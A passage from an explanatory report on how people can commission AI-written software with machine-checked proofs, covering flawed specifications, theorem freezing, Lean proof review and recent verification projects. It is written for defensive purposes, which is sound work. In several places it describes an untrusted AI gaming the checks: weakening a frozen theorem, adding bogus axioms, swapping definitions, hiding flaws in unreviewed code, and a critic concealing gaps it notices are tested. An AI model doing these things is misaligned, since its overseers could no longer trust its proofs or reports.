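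In *From Specs to Apps*, Said, Morio and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic and cryptographic operations of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web while the apps ran, and a monitor reported any step that their formal model didn't permit. The monitor detected security faults that the researchers had injected, and it revealed undocumented differences between Signal's library and WhatsApp's modified copy. It can't detect side channels, memory leaks or errors on paths not exercised during the test. It would also accept an app that never sent a message, because it checks only that the model allows each message sent.

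Comparisons like these show whether a model matches current practice. If current practice has a flaw, a faithful model will have the same one.

### True for the wrong reason

Suppose a specification requires the component to answer every request within a second of its arrival. If a mistake elsewhere in the model prevents any request from arriving, the specification is *vacuously* true, and every component satisfies it, including one that does nothing.

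Engineers at IBM found a mechanical way to detect this, which is to replace part of the statement with something absurd and check whether the proof still succeeds. If "whenever a request arrives, 0 = 1" is also provable, the original proof didn't depend on the part about answering within a second. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and colleagues (1997), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Each time, this pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its surroundings. Specialists wrote these specifications for their own chips, so a beginner's rate is unlikely to be lower.

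A contradiction can also make a specification useless, and the harm depends on where it is. If a postcondition contradicts itself, no program can meet it, and the failure is obvious because the producer returns nothing. The last condition in the table has this defect for the empty list, which has no largest number. If the contradiction is in the precondition or in the assumptions about the world, every program passes, so nobody notices the mistake. The defence is to give one specific input and one specific state of the world that together satisfy all the assumptions.

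That defence doesn't work if the component can make an assumption false later. Some tools build a controller automatically from a specification, usually one of this form:

`if (the environment behaves) then (the controller does its job)`

Suppose the specification for a lift controller says that if whoever stands in the doorway eventually moves out of it, then the lift eventually answers every call. The designers need the first part because a lift can't answer calls while someone blocks its doors for ever. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the tool looks for a strategy under which that never happens. The controller could answer the calls, but it could also close the doors on a passenger and keep them closed. The doorway would then never be clear again, so the first part would be false and the whole statement true, even though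 the lift never moves. The proof that the controller meets its specification would be valid, and the check for contradictions would find nothing wrong, because there is also an example in which people do clear the doorway.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, write that synthesis tools often produce controllers that win by making the environment violate the assumptions about it. They add a condition that the controller must always leave the environment able to satisfy those assumptions. An AI producer that searches widely for designs could come across such a controller without any malicious intent. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, the assumption that the water plant's valve shuts within ten seconds belongs to W, but a controller that opened and shut the valve thousands of times a day might wear it out and make the assumption false.

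The emptiest specification has no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the results, but only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the others, Dafny had established properties such as termination, but nothing general about whether the output was right. The worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model followed the prompt's example. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting verifier acceptance as a single score. They also found that 1.9 per cent of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written definition of correctness. They caution that a postcondition can be meaningful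 without such a reference, so 5.3 per cent is the fairer figure.

### What else follows from it

An expert who can't read logic can still judge a specification's consequences when they are stated in ordinary words. For example, if a hospital has specified who may open which records, someone could use the prover to check whether a doctor who moved to another ward yesterday can still open her old patients' files. The answer may be yes when the hospital wanted no, or the hospital may find that nobody had ever decided. Working out consequences is a good way to expose rules that look sensible separately but clash when combined, though it depends on someone asking the right question.

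Wi-Fi security shows what happens when nobody tests whether a specification says what was meant. WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks, begins each connection with an exchange of messages that gives both devices a fresh key. Earlier proofs had shown that an attacker can't learn this key and that each device knows which other device it is talking to. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, and the attacker could then decrypt some of the traffic. The proofs were still correct, but they covered only the secrecy of the key and the identity of the devices, not how often a device may install a key. As Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times about software verification in general, designers can't anticipate everything that will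 go wrong once people start using an application.

Asking two groups to formalise the same text separately relies less on anyone's list of questions. A prover then tries to show that the two specifications are equivalent. If they aren't, it may find an input and an output that one permits and the other forbids, and someone who knows the purpose can say which specification is right. The original wording often turns out to be ambiguous. AI makes this method practical. VentureBeat reports that Theorem, a verification startup, used AI to translate 1,276 problems from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean and to prove each translation equivalent to its original. The company estimates that this would have taken people 2.7 person-years. Theorem was checking translations, though, so a mistake in a Rocq original would have carried over into Lean without making the equivalence proof fail.

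Separate authors make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 people write a program from the same description and ran the programs on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment tested programs rather than specifications, but specification writers also work from the same prose. Two copies of one AI model are probably even less independent than two people, because they have the same training.

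An AI critic can search for flaws in a specification without a list of questions. People give it the specification and ask for a component they would not want, along with a proof that the component meets the specification. The first attempt at specifying a sort required only that the output be in order, so an obvious answer is a program that always returns an empty list. People don't have to trust the critic, because the proof checker confirms that the component meets the specification and they can see for themselves that they don't want it.

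A critic that reports no gap provides much weaker evidence than one that reports a gap, because it may have missed one. If it is a copy of the producer, it may also have an incentive to hide one. People can estimate the critic's skill by removing a condition from a sound specification and checking whether it reports the omission. This estimate is less useful if the critic can tell it is being tested, since it could then report the planted gaps and hide a real one.

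### Where errors turned up in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Properties of each system's software had been proved, but by reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs that the proofs had missed. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

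| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools used in the verification | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. Most of the eleven bugs in the connecting code violated the verified part's assumptions about its surroundings, a smaller-scale version of the problem at Warsaw. Only three bugs were in specifications, but a wrong specification is harder to notice than a crash in the connecting code, because any behavior it permits counts as correct in the proof. The sample is also small, and the search may have missed some errors.

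samsclass.info, a news page for a computer security class, describes a more recent case that fits the same pattern. Someone used Claude for fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and found two bugs, apparently in software verified with Lean. Both bugs were outside the verified code. The item is too brief to show much by itself.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) makes a more serious accusation. It reports six vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, and claims that the verified code also had bugs. The two companies are openly quarrelling and this is one side's account, so someone independent needs to examine the bugs before the claim can count against verification.

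### When an AI does the translating

People increasingly use AI to translate their ordinary sentences into formal logic, which is called *autoformalisation*. The typical error is a specification that is well-formed but doesn't mean what the person intended. For example, if the instruction is to put the red block on the blue one, a translation that swaps the two blocks is still well-formed, so a syntax checker won't detect the error.

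*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of AI agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The lower figure matches the published result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the Planetarium benchmark, where 96.1 per cent of its translations were well-formed. Models have improved a great deal since, so the error rate is probably out of date. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

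Vempaty and colleagues report newer results for Claude Opus 4.7. Their system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separately written specification. On one set of Rust problems it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124, or 11.5 per cent, failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 failed, or 14.8 per cent. A failure could come from a specification that doesn't capture the problem, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or an error in the tests, and these totals don't show how often each was the cause. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests on the harder set, 535 also passed the four further checks, so about 35 per cent of the 1,545 fully verified programs passed everything.

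Several of the remaining errors may come from a bias towards whatever the model can prove. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked GPT-6 Astra to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

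Bastounis and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in OpenAI's formalisation of its announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function's transform using four more derivatives of the function itself. The closest Lean version uses five, which makes it a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, but they don't say that the proof is wrong.

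In these examples, the proof took a different route but still reached the intended theorem. That would be harmless for a component, since its users rely only on the theorem. The danger is that an AI changes the theorem too. If it can't prove "the tank never overflows", it may prove "the tank never overflows if the inflow is constant" and describe the result in the original words. People can guard against this by settling the formal statement before the proof begins and comparing it, character by character, with the one the checker accepts.

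Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the problem is harder than the halting problem. This is less discouraging for someone commissioning a component, who can usually ask the writer what an ambiguous sentence meant.

### Can anyone read it?

All these tests assume that somebody can study the specification closely. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that anyone would. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long and dull. They also argued that the specification of a real system, unlike that of a textbook sorting algorithm, would be about as long and arbitrary as the program, so it would get no more scrutiny than the program.

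Proof checkers have dealt with the first half of the objection, since a machine checks every line of the proof. The second half concerns the specification, and the usual reply is that a specification can be far shorter than its proof. Sorting a list of numbers takes two lines to specify, but an operating system kernel takes many more. For the kernel seL4, the abstract specification ran to about 4,900 lines, the C code to 8,700 and the proof to some 200,000 (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). A team can review 4,900 lines, but it's a serious job, and the specification is still more than half as long as the program.

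The ratio can be much better when the property is narrow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points, typically some 600,000 lines each. The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are usually short programs, so a person can read the test and leave the proof to the checker.

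The objection still has force in other projects. VentureBeat reports that one customer of Theorem began with a 1,500-page specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that in Google DeepMind's verification of Signal's encryption library, people and AI agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the machine code. Reviewers need to read only the definitions and the statements of the main theorems. But if those made up one per cent of the 1.2 million lines, they would come to 12,000 lines, more than twice the length of seL4's specification.

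De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right about some components but not others, and people can find out which kind they have before they commission anything. If the part a human must read is too long, they can verify a narrower property or a smaller component.

### When the producer writes the specification

A proof gives less assurance when the producer of a component also writes its specification, which people may be tempted to allow when the specification is long. The producer can deliberately leave a flaw in the component and write a specification that permits it, and the proof will still be valid. The same can happen by accident if the producer misunderstands the task, because its program and its specification will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

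June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who took part in the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI automate their specifications may get a false sense of security, according to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia. The same article reports that the company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the code with its own tests.

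Both have a commercial interest in their claims. Proofcraft sells verification by experts and would lose customers if people believed that an AI could do the whole job. Antithesis sells the alternative to proof, and its press release (Antithesis, 2026) advertises a service that runs software in simulation to find the faults that AI programmers leave behind. The warning about specifications doesn't depend on who gave it, because the circularity is a matter of logic. Wilson's experience is harder to assess. If the flaws were in code that the proofs didn't cover, they repeat what Fonseca and colleagues found. If they were in the verified code, they would suggest that the specifications were wrong, which would be a much stronger argument for testing after a proof.

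A recent example from Anthropic shows the usefulness and limits of a producer's own specifications. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's Claude Code product, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of its software, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call the result good news but say that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. (They work for Runtime Verification, which also sells verification services.) It doesn't matter that an AI chose what to formalise when the aim is to find bugs, because a bug is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but a claim that no bugs remain depends entirely on that choice.

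Human review reduces the circularity only if people decide what to review. In the Signal project, according to Tom's Hardware, the AI flagged one per cent of the code for people to examine. This is a sensible use of experts' time if the AI only makes honest mistakes, but a deceptive AI would leave whatever it was hiding in the other 99 per cent.

A more reliable approach is to take the specification from something the producer didn't write. Anthropic did this by using existing fuzz tests, for which the libraries' maintainers had decided what to test before Claude was involved. Claude still translated each test into logic, but a person can compare a short test with its translation. The resulting guarantee is modest. A decompression library could satisfy a specification that forbids crashes and still return the wrong data every time. RBC-Ukraine reports that the proofs rule out failures at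 the chosen entry points under stated conditions, for programs that run a single thread in a simulated Linux environment.

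## Getting the component and its proof from an AI

Once people have tested and accepted a specification, they can ask an AI for the component. The AI may need many attempts to get both the program and the proof right, so it usually submits a draft to the proof checker, reads the errors and tries again.

### Once round the loop

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, describe Microsoft's verification of its SymCrypt library and include a function small enough to follow by hand. It comes, in simplified form, from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The function takes a whole number x below 6,658 and returns the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. Division is slow on most processors, so the code multiplies instead:

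`quotient := (x · 1290168) >> 32`
`result := x − quotient · 3329`

Here `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the remainder. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32 / 3,329, rounded up. Suppose an AI had to produce this function from scratch.

1. People write the theorem and freeze it. For every x below 6,658, the function must finish without an arithmetic overflow and return the remainder of x divided by 3,329.
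2. The AI writes the code, but it rounds the constant down to 1,290,167.
3. The AI writes a proof and runs the checker, which rejects it. The error message contains the statement that remains unproved, namely that the result equals the remainder.
4. The AI splits that statement into two lemmas. If x is below 3,329, the quotient should be 0, and the proof of this succeeds. If x is 3,329 or more, the quotient should be 1, which requires the product to be at least 2^32. At x = 3,329 the product is 1,353 too small, so the function returns 3,329 instead of 0.
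5. The AI rounds the constant up. Both lemmas now have proofs, and together they prove the theorem.

The wrong constant gives a wrong answer for only one of the 6,658 permitted inputs. Someone who tested a few dozen at random would almost certainly have missed it.

A rejected proof doesn't show by itself whether the program is wrong or the AI has just not found the right argument. Splitting the proof into lemmas helps, because a small false statement often has a counterexample that is easy to find. It also lets several agents work on a large proof at once. People don't have to read the lemmas. Ho and colleagues count them, along with loop invariants and intermediate specifications, among the things nobody needs to trust, because Lean checks them all. (In this case the proof automation that Ho and colleagues added to Lean finds the whole argument, and the published proof is two lines long.)

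### Keeping the theorem out of the AI's reach

At step 4, the AI could more easily have added "x is not 3,329" to the precondition. The checker would then have accepted the faulty program, because the proof of the altered theorem would be valid. An AI might do this without hostile intent if its training had rewarded it for getting proofs accepted.

The producer therefore needs to be able to read the specification but must not be able to change it. In the experiments in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), the agent reads the theorem from `target.lean` and submits its answer in a separate file, `candidate.lean`. It may compile any number of drafts, but the final answer must compile and then pass integrity checks, which reject unfinished proofs, unauthorised axioms and attempts to bypass Lean's checker.

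*Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that instead keeps everything in one file. Its instructions tell the coding agent to write only between certain marked lines and to leave the specification, the theorem and the list of imported files alone. The imports matter because they contain definitions. If an AI could swap in a file that defined "remainder" differently, the theorem would look the same but mean something else. Written instructions are enough for an agent that follows them, but if the AI isn't trusted, people should restore the original protected text before the final check and run that check on a machine the AI can't alter.

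*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which people trust no agent, solver or translation by default. It warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they produce verified software. It also concedes that ordinary code protects the specifications, and calls this the weaker link.

The loop makes any gap in the specification more dangerous, because an AI that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is in effect searching for gaps. People should therefore test the specification before the loop starts, since any gap they leave may become a flaw in the component.

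Sometimes the frozen theorem is wrong. If people had forgotten to limit x, even the correct constant would fail at x = 2,173,836, where the quotient comes out one too large and the subtraction goes below zero. The AI can't prove a false theorem, but it can report this value of x. People then decide whether to add a limit or ask for a different program, and freeze the new version before the loop resumes.

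### What a proof used to cost

Before AI could do this work, experts wrote the proofs by hand. The proof of the seL4 kernel has about 23 lines for each line of C. Klein and colleagues put the total effort at about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the seL4 proof itself and the rest on tools and libraries.

The other standard example is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it generates behaves as the C program prescribes. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), about three-quarters of them proof. CompCert has since grown, and people now usually quote 100,000 lines and six person-years. Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but these are evidently person-years, not calendar years.

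Proofs took so much work that only a few programs were worth proving. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* explains why anyone planning to control AI with proofs needs to know how much work they take now. A wrong estimate may lead planners to design a scheme that takes too much work to carry out, or to leave out proofs that would have been well worth the effort. The post also separates the work of a first proof from work that recurs. A small change to a program can break a long proof, so software that changes every week may take more work to keep verified than it took to verify.

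### From benchmarks to a working library

In 2025, language models were still poor at writing a program together with its proof. *Verina*, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks that Ye, Yan and colleagues published that May, measured the two skills separately. The best model wrote correct code for more than half of the tasks, but on a single attempt it proved fewer than 5 per cent of the theorems. Every method tested on *Clever*, another Lean benchmark from the same month, struggled to achieve full verification.

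Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a much larger test in September 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. *Vericoding* is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has more than 12,000 specifications, and models solved 82 per cent of those in Dafny, 44 per cent of those in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent of those in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap because Dafny passes most of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean user has to supply more of the argument. In return, relying on Lean means trusting much less software.

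Models have improved so much since then that these scores are mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Trivet used Lean to prove every valid compiler rewrite in its test set. Most benchmark problems also fit on a page, so high scores on them wouldn't show that an AI can verify a large program. Real projects are better evidence.

In one such project, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified part of the compiler for Move, a programming language for financial contracts. That part checks how programs share data. According to the Lean slides, the proof runs to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the repairs and the routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, one of which took two days. The speed-up of four or five times is a rough figure because the time without AI is only an estimate.

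*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents began with a finished compiler and proof, for which other people had already made the hard choices, so this time is not comparable to the original six person-years. The result does suggest that translating a large proof has become fairly easy.

The SymCrypt project is a more useful guide to how much work verification takes, because its engineers had to prove things about code that Microsoft ships. A tool called Aeneas turns each Rust function into a Lean function that returns either a value or a failure, such as an overflow. Agents then prove that the Lean function never fails and always gives the result the standard requires. Ho and colleagues have verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 lines of Lean for every line of Rust. They also found minor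 flaws in the deployed code.

At the start of the project, before AI was much help, the team spent about six months on one layer of ML-KEM. An agent now formalises, implements and verifies another whole algorithm in about a week, and people then spend a few days reviewing it. Ho and colleagues decline to treat this as a measure of productivity because both their tools and the agents changed significantly during the project. Still, the change is large enough to matter even if AI accounts for only part of it.

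Agents also repair proofs when the code changes, which used to be one of the most tedious parts of verification. The engineers spend more of their time on the specifications and the statements of the main theorems. They copy each standard into Lean nearly line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side, and they refuse to simplify the specification to make a proof easier. That rule would have added a lot of work when people wrote the proofs, but agents now do that work, so the engineers can choose the specification that is easiest to read.

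### Signal, down to the machine code

The largest project so far is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for proving properties of software. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the system had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. They used libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption, compiled to machine code for 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64). A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it needs a precise description of what every instruction does.

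The agents, which ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, began with that description, defining in Lean how AArch64 instructions, registers and memory behave and how Linux runs a program. People and several AI models then translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every one. The agents wrote one body of proof about the protocol's mathematics and a much longer one connecting it to the machine code. The work took four weeks.

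The theorems cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so someone who steals a key should be unable to read earlier messages and should lose access to later ones after the keys have changed. This doesn't help against an attacker who keeps access to the phone and takes each new key.

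Libnanews, a news site, puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. (The summary attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives only "over three million", and it isn't clear why the figures differ.) The trusted text is thus

`26,000 / 6,500,000 = 0.4 per cent`

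of the length of the proof, or one line for every 250. Reviewers who read 500 lines a day would need 52 working days between them to read the trusted lines, against 13,000 for the proof. The length of the proof itself hardly matters any more. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced ten days later has about 17 million lines. The 26,000 lines are still a lot to read with care, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

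| Project | Code | Formal text | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert, 2009 | about 5,900 lines of Coq | 42,000 lines, including the code | about 3 person-years |
| SymCrypt, 2026 | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | now about a week of agent time and a few days of review per algorithm |
| Signal, 2026 | a compiled program that uses libsignal | about 6.5 million lines | four weeks, at an undisclosed cost |

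The last column mixes human labour, computing and calendar time, so it can't show how much cheaper proofs have become. Google hasn't disclosed what the Signal work cost, and four weeks could still have been expensive if the work took a vast amount of computing. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) adds that the researchers acknowledged having a head start because others had already verified smaller portions of Signal's code. That earlier work was part of Signal Shot, a public project that the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the organisation behind Lean started in April 2026 to verify the whole app. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes an earlier effort on the core of Signal's new post-quantum code, where the proofs run again whenever engineers change the program.

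The agents flagged about one per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. ETV Bharat explains that Lean had checked the rest, which partly addresses the worry that a deceptive AI would hide something there. Lean would reject a false proof, but it wouldn't catch a misleading definition that the agents chose not to flag. People don't have to rely on the agents to find which definitions to check, because an ordinary program can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on.

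DeepMind also tested the system on a separate copy of the code, after putting back two bugs that Signal had fixed long before. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. It also shows that the specification isn't so weak that every program meets it. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the team chose them. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

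### What the Signal proof leaves out

Some headlines suggested that DeepMind had proved Signal secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) is more careful. The proof covers a *harness*, a small program built around libsignal that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, and it doesn't cover the whole library. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* lists other omissions:

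- group conversations, and people who use Signal on several devices;
- some of the guarantees against attack by quantum computers;
- the Signal app itself, and WhatsApp and Google Messages, which use the same protocol;
- the code of some basic cryptographic functions, which the researchers assumed to be secure.

The last item is an assumption in the proof, so a fault in one of those functions could break the guarantee for the conversations the theorems describe. The other items are outside the proof's scope. For example, if someone added code to the app that copied each message before encryption, every theorem would still be true.

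These limits are not unusual. SymCrypt's proofs also don't cover timing leaks, which its engineers test for separately. DeepMind may well be right that it is the first to verify the implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this" by any method, but the claim should be stated with all of these limits.

The researchers' statement most relevant to relying on proofs from an untrusted AI, quoted by Tom's Hardware, is that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". In a Wired interview reported by Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri objected to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam one has written oneself. His team used models to help draft the specifications, but people approved them. If agents keep getting better at proofs, the effort needed to produce a verified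 component will depend mainly on how long experts take to write and approve its specification.

### Proving a design the AI made itself

People wrote Signal's code, so AlphaProof Code tests whether AI can prove things about an existing program, not whether it can design a good one. People also wrote Move, CompCert and the SymCrypt code that Microsoft has deployed, so the same limit applies to work on them.

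There is also some evidence on design. Ho and colleagues had agents write code and proof together for new optimisations and whole algorithms in SymCrypt. They have tested and verified this code but don't claim that it is ready for production. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote Lean programs to run faster and proved that each new version was correct. Some of the changes went beyond tidying, such as reordering a computation or removing an intermediate data structure. The gains were smaller for whole applications than for single functions, and in four scenarios the application didn't get faster. This is common in this kind of work, because if a program spends 5 per cent of its time in a function, making that function twice as fast saves only 2.5 per cent of the total.

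An AI that designs a program can choose a structure that makes the proof easy, while an AI proving someone else's program can't. But the easiest program to prove correct is often a slow one, and *Maestro* tells its coding agent not to make an implementation slower merely to simplify its proof. Where speed or memory matters, people should put a limit in the specification or measure the component themselves, because an untrusted producer may ignore a request that the checker doesn't enforce.

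## Checking the proof and the choices it leaves to the AI

A component with an accepted proof can still be a bad one to install. The checker may have accepted something that doesn't prove the frozen theorem. Or the proof may be valid, but the AI may have used the freedom the theorem left it to pick a design that nobody would want.

### What acceptance depends on

An AI usually writes a Lean proof as a series of commands, such as "split into two cases" or "simplify". Lean runs these commands to construct a complete argument in a much simpler logical language. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that argument. The kernel should reject any faulty argument that a buggy command constructs, so nobody has to trust the commands.

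People have to trust the kernel, because a bug in it could make it accept an invalid step. They also have to trust the *axioms*, the statements the proof assumes. For example, the faulty remainder function went wrong only at x = 3,329. An AI could prove it correct by adding the axiom "no number equals 3,329". The AI could then prove anything else too, because the axiom contradicts the fact that 3,329 equals itself. The definitions of the terms in the theorem matter just as much. Finally, the kernel is a program, so its result depends on the compiler that translated it and on the operating system and processor that run it.

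How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to mislead people or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, it's usually enough to look for the two blue ticks that Lean's editor displays beside a proved theorem.

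### The review, step by step

A malicious proof can do damage before anyone checks it, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean builds them. The reviewer should therefore build the AI's files in a *sandbox*, which stops them from altering the rest of the machine, and export the proof as plain data. The review can then proceed in five steps.

1. Compare the theorem the AI proved with the frozen specification. A program should do this, using a copy the AI couldn't change, and it should also compare every definition the statement uses. Reading the theorem on a screen isn't enough, because the text may not match the logic underneath. In a mailing-list thread with Schmalz, users of the proof assistant Isabelle discussed a system that would read "False" as "True".
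2. List the axioms. Lean can print every axiom a theorem relies on, including those its lemmas use. The official guide treats three as harmless. Roughly, they are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that related objects become equal when one groups them together. Any other axiom needs an explanation. One of them, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means that the proof relied on compiled code to do a calculation. This is fast, but outside checkers can't repeat it, so a reviewer who doesn't trust the producer should refuse it.
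3. Look for unfinished steps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and carry on, which is handy in a draft. The blue ticks appear even if a theorem depends on a lemma with such a gap. The list of axioms exposes it, because Lean records every gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`.
4. Recheck the exported proof with kernels that different people have written in different programming languages.
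5. Rebuild the component from its source on a clean machine, and install that build. If the theorem is about the source code, a compiled program that the AI sends along with it may be something else entirely.

A tool described in Lean's *Comparator* does most of the first four steps. It takes a file with the trusted theorem and a file with the AI's proof, confirms that the statements match, rejects any axiom people haven't permitted, and checks the proof with Lean's official kernel. It can also run nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, so that the result holds as long as either kernel is correct. People still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and they must have written the right theorem. They also shouldn't have compiled the AI's files on that machine beforehand, since this could have changed the trusted theorem.

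The steps work on very large proofs. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and separate checkers then validated the exported proof.

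Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one reviewer, Sutherland, compiled all 175,187 files from source and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and a newer one, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. He also checked whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This tests the theorem's statement, and people can apply the same kind of test to any specification.

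Alpöge's reviewers had a short statement to read, and other people had already put it in a public library. Few people commissioning a component will have that advantage. The reviewers of the Signal proof had far more to read.

### When the checker is wrong

Almost every well-known proof assistant has had a *soundness bug*, which lets it accept a false theorem. In 2026 people found several in Lean, often with the help of AI, and two checkers accepted an invalid AI-assisted disproof of a famous conjecture.

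Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first of the two kernel bugs fixed that July. The bug could have let a malicious program get any statement accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that the comparator prevents this. Ramana Kumar discovered the second bug, which was worse and was fixed six days later. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the comparator gave no protection against it when using only the official kernel.

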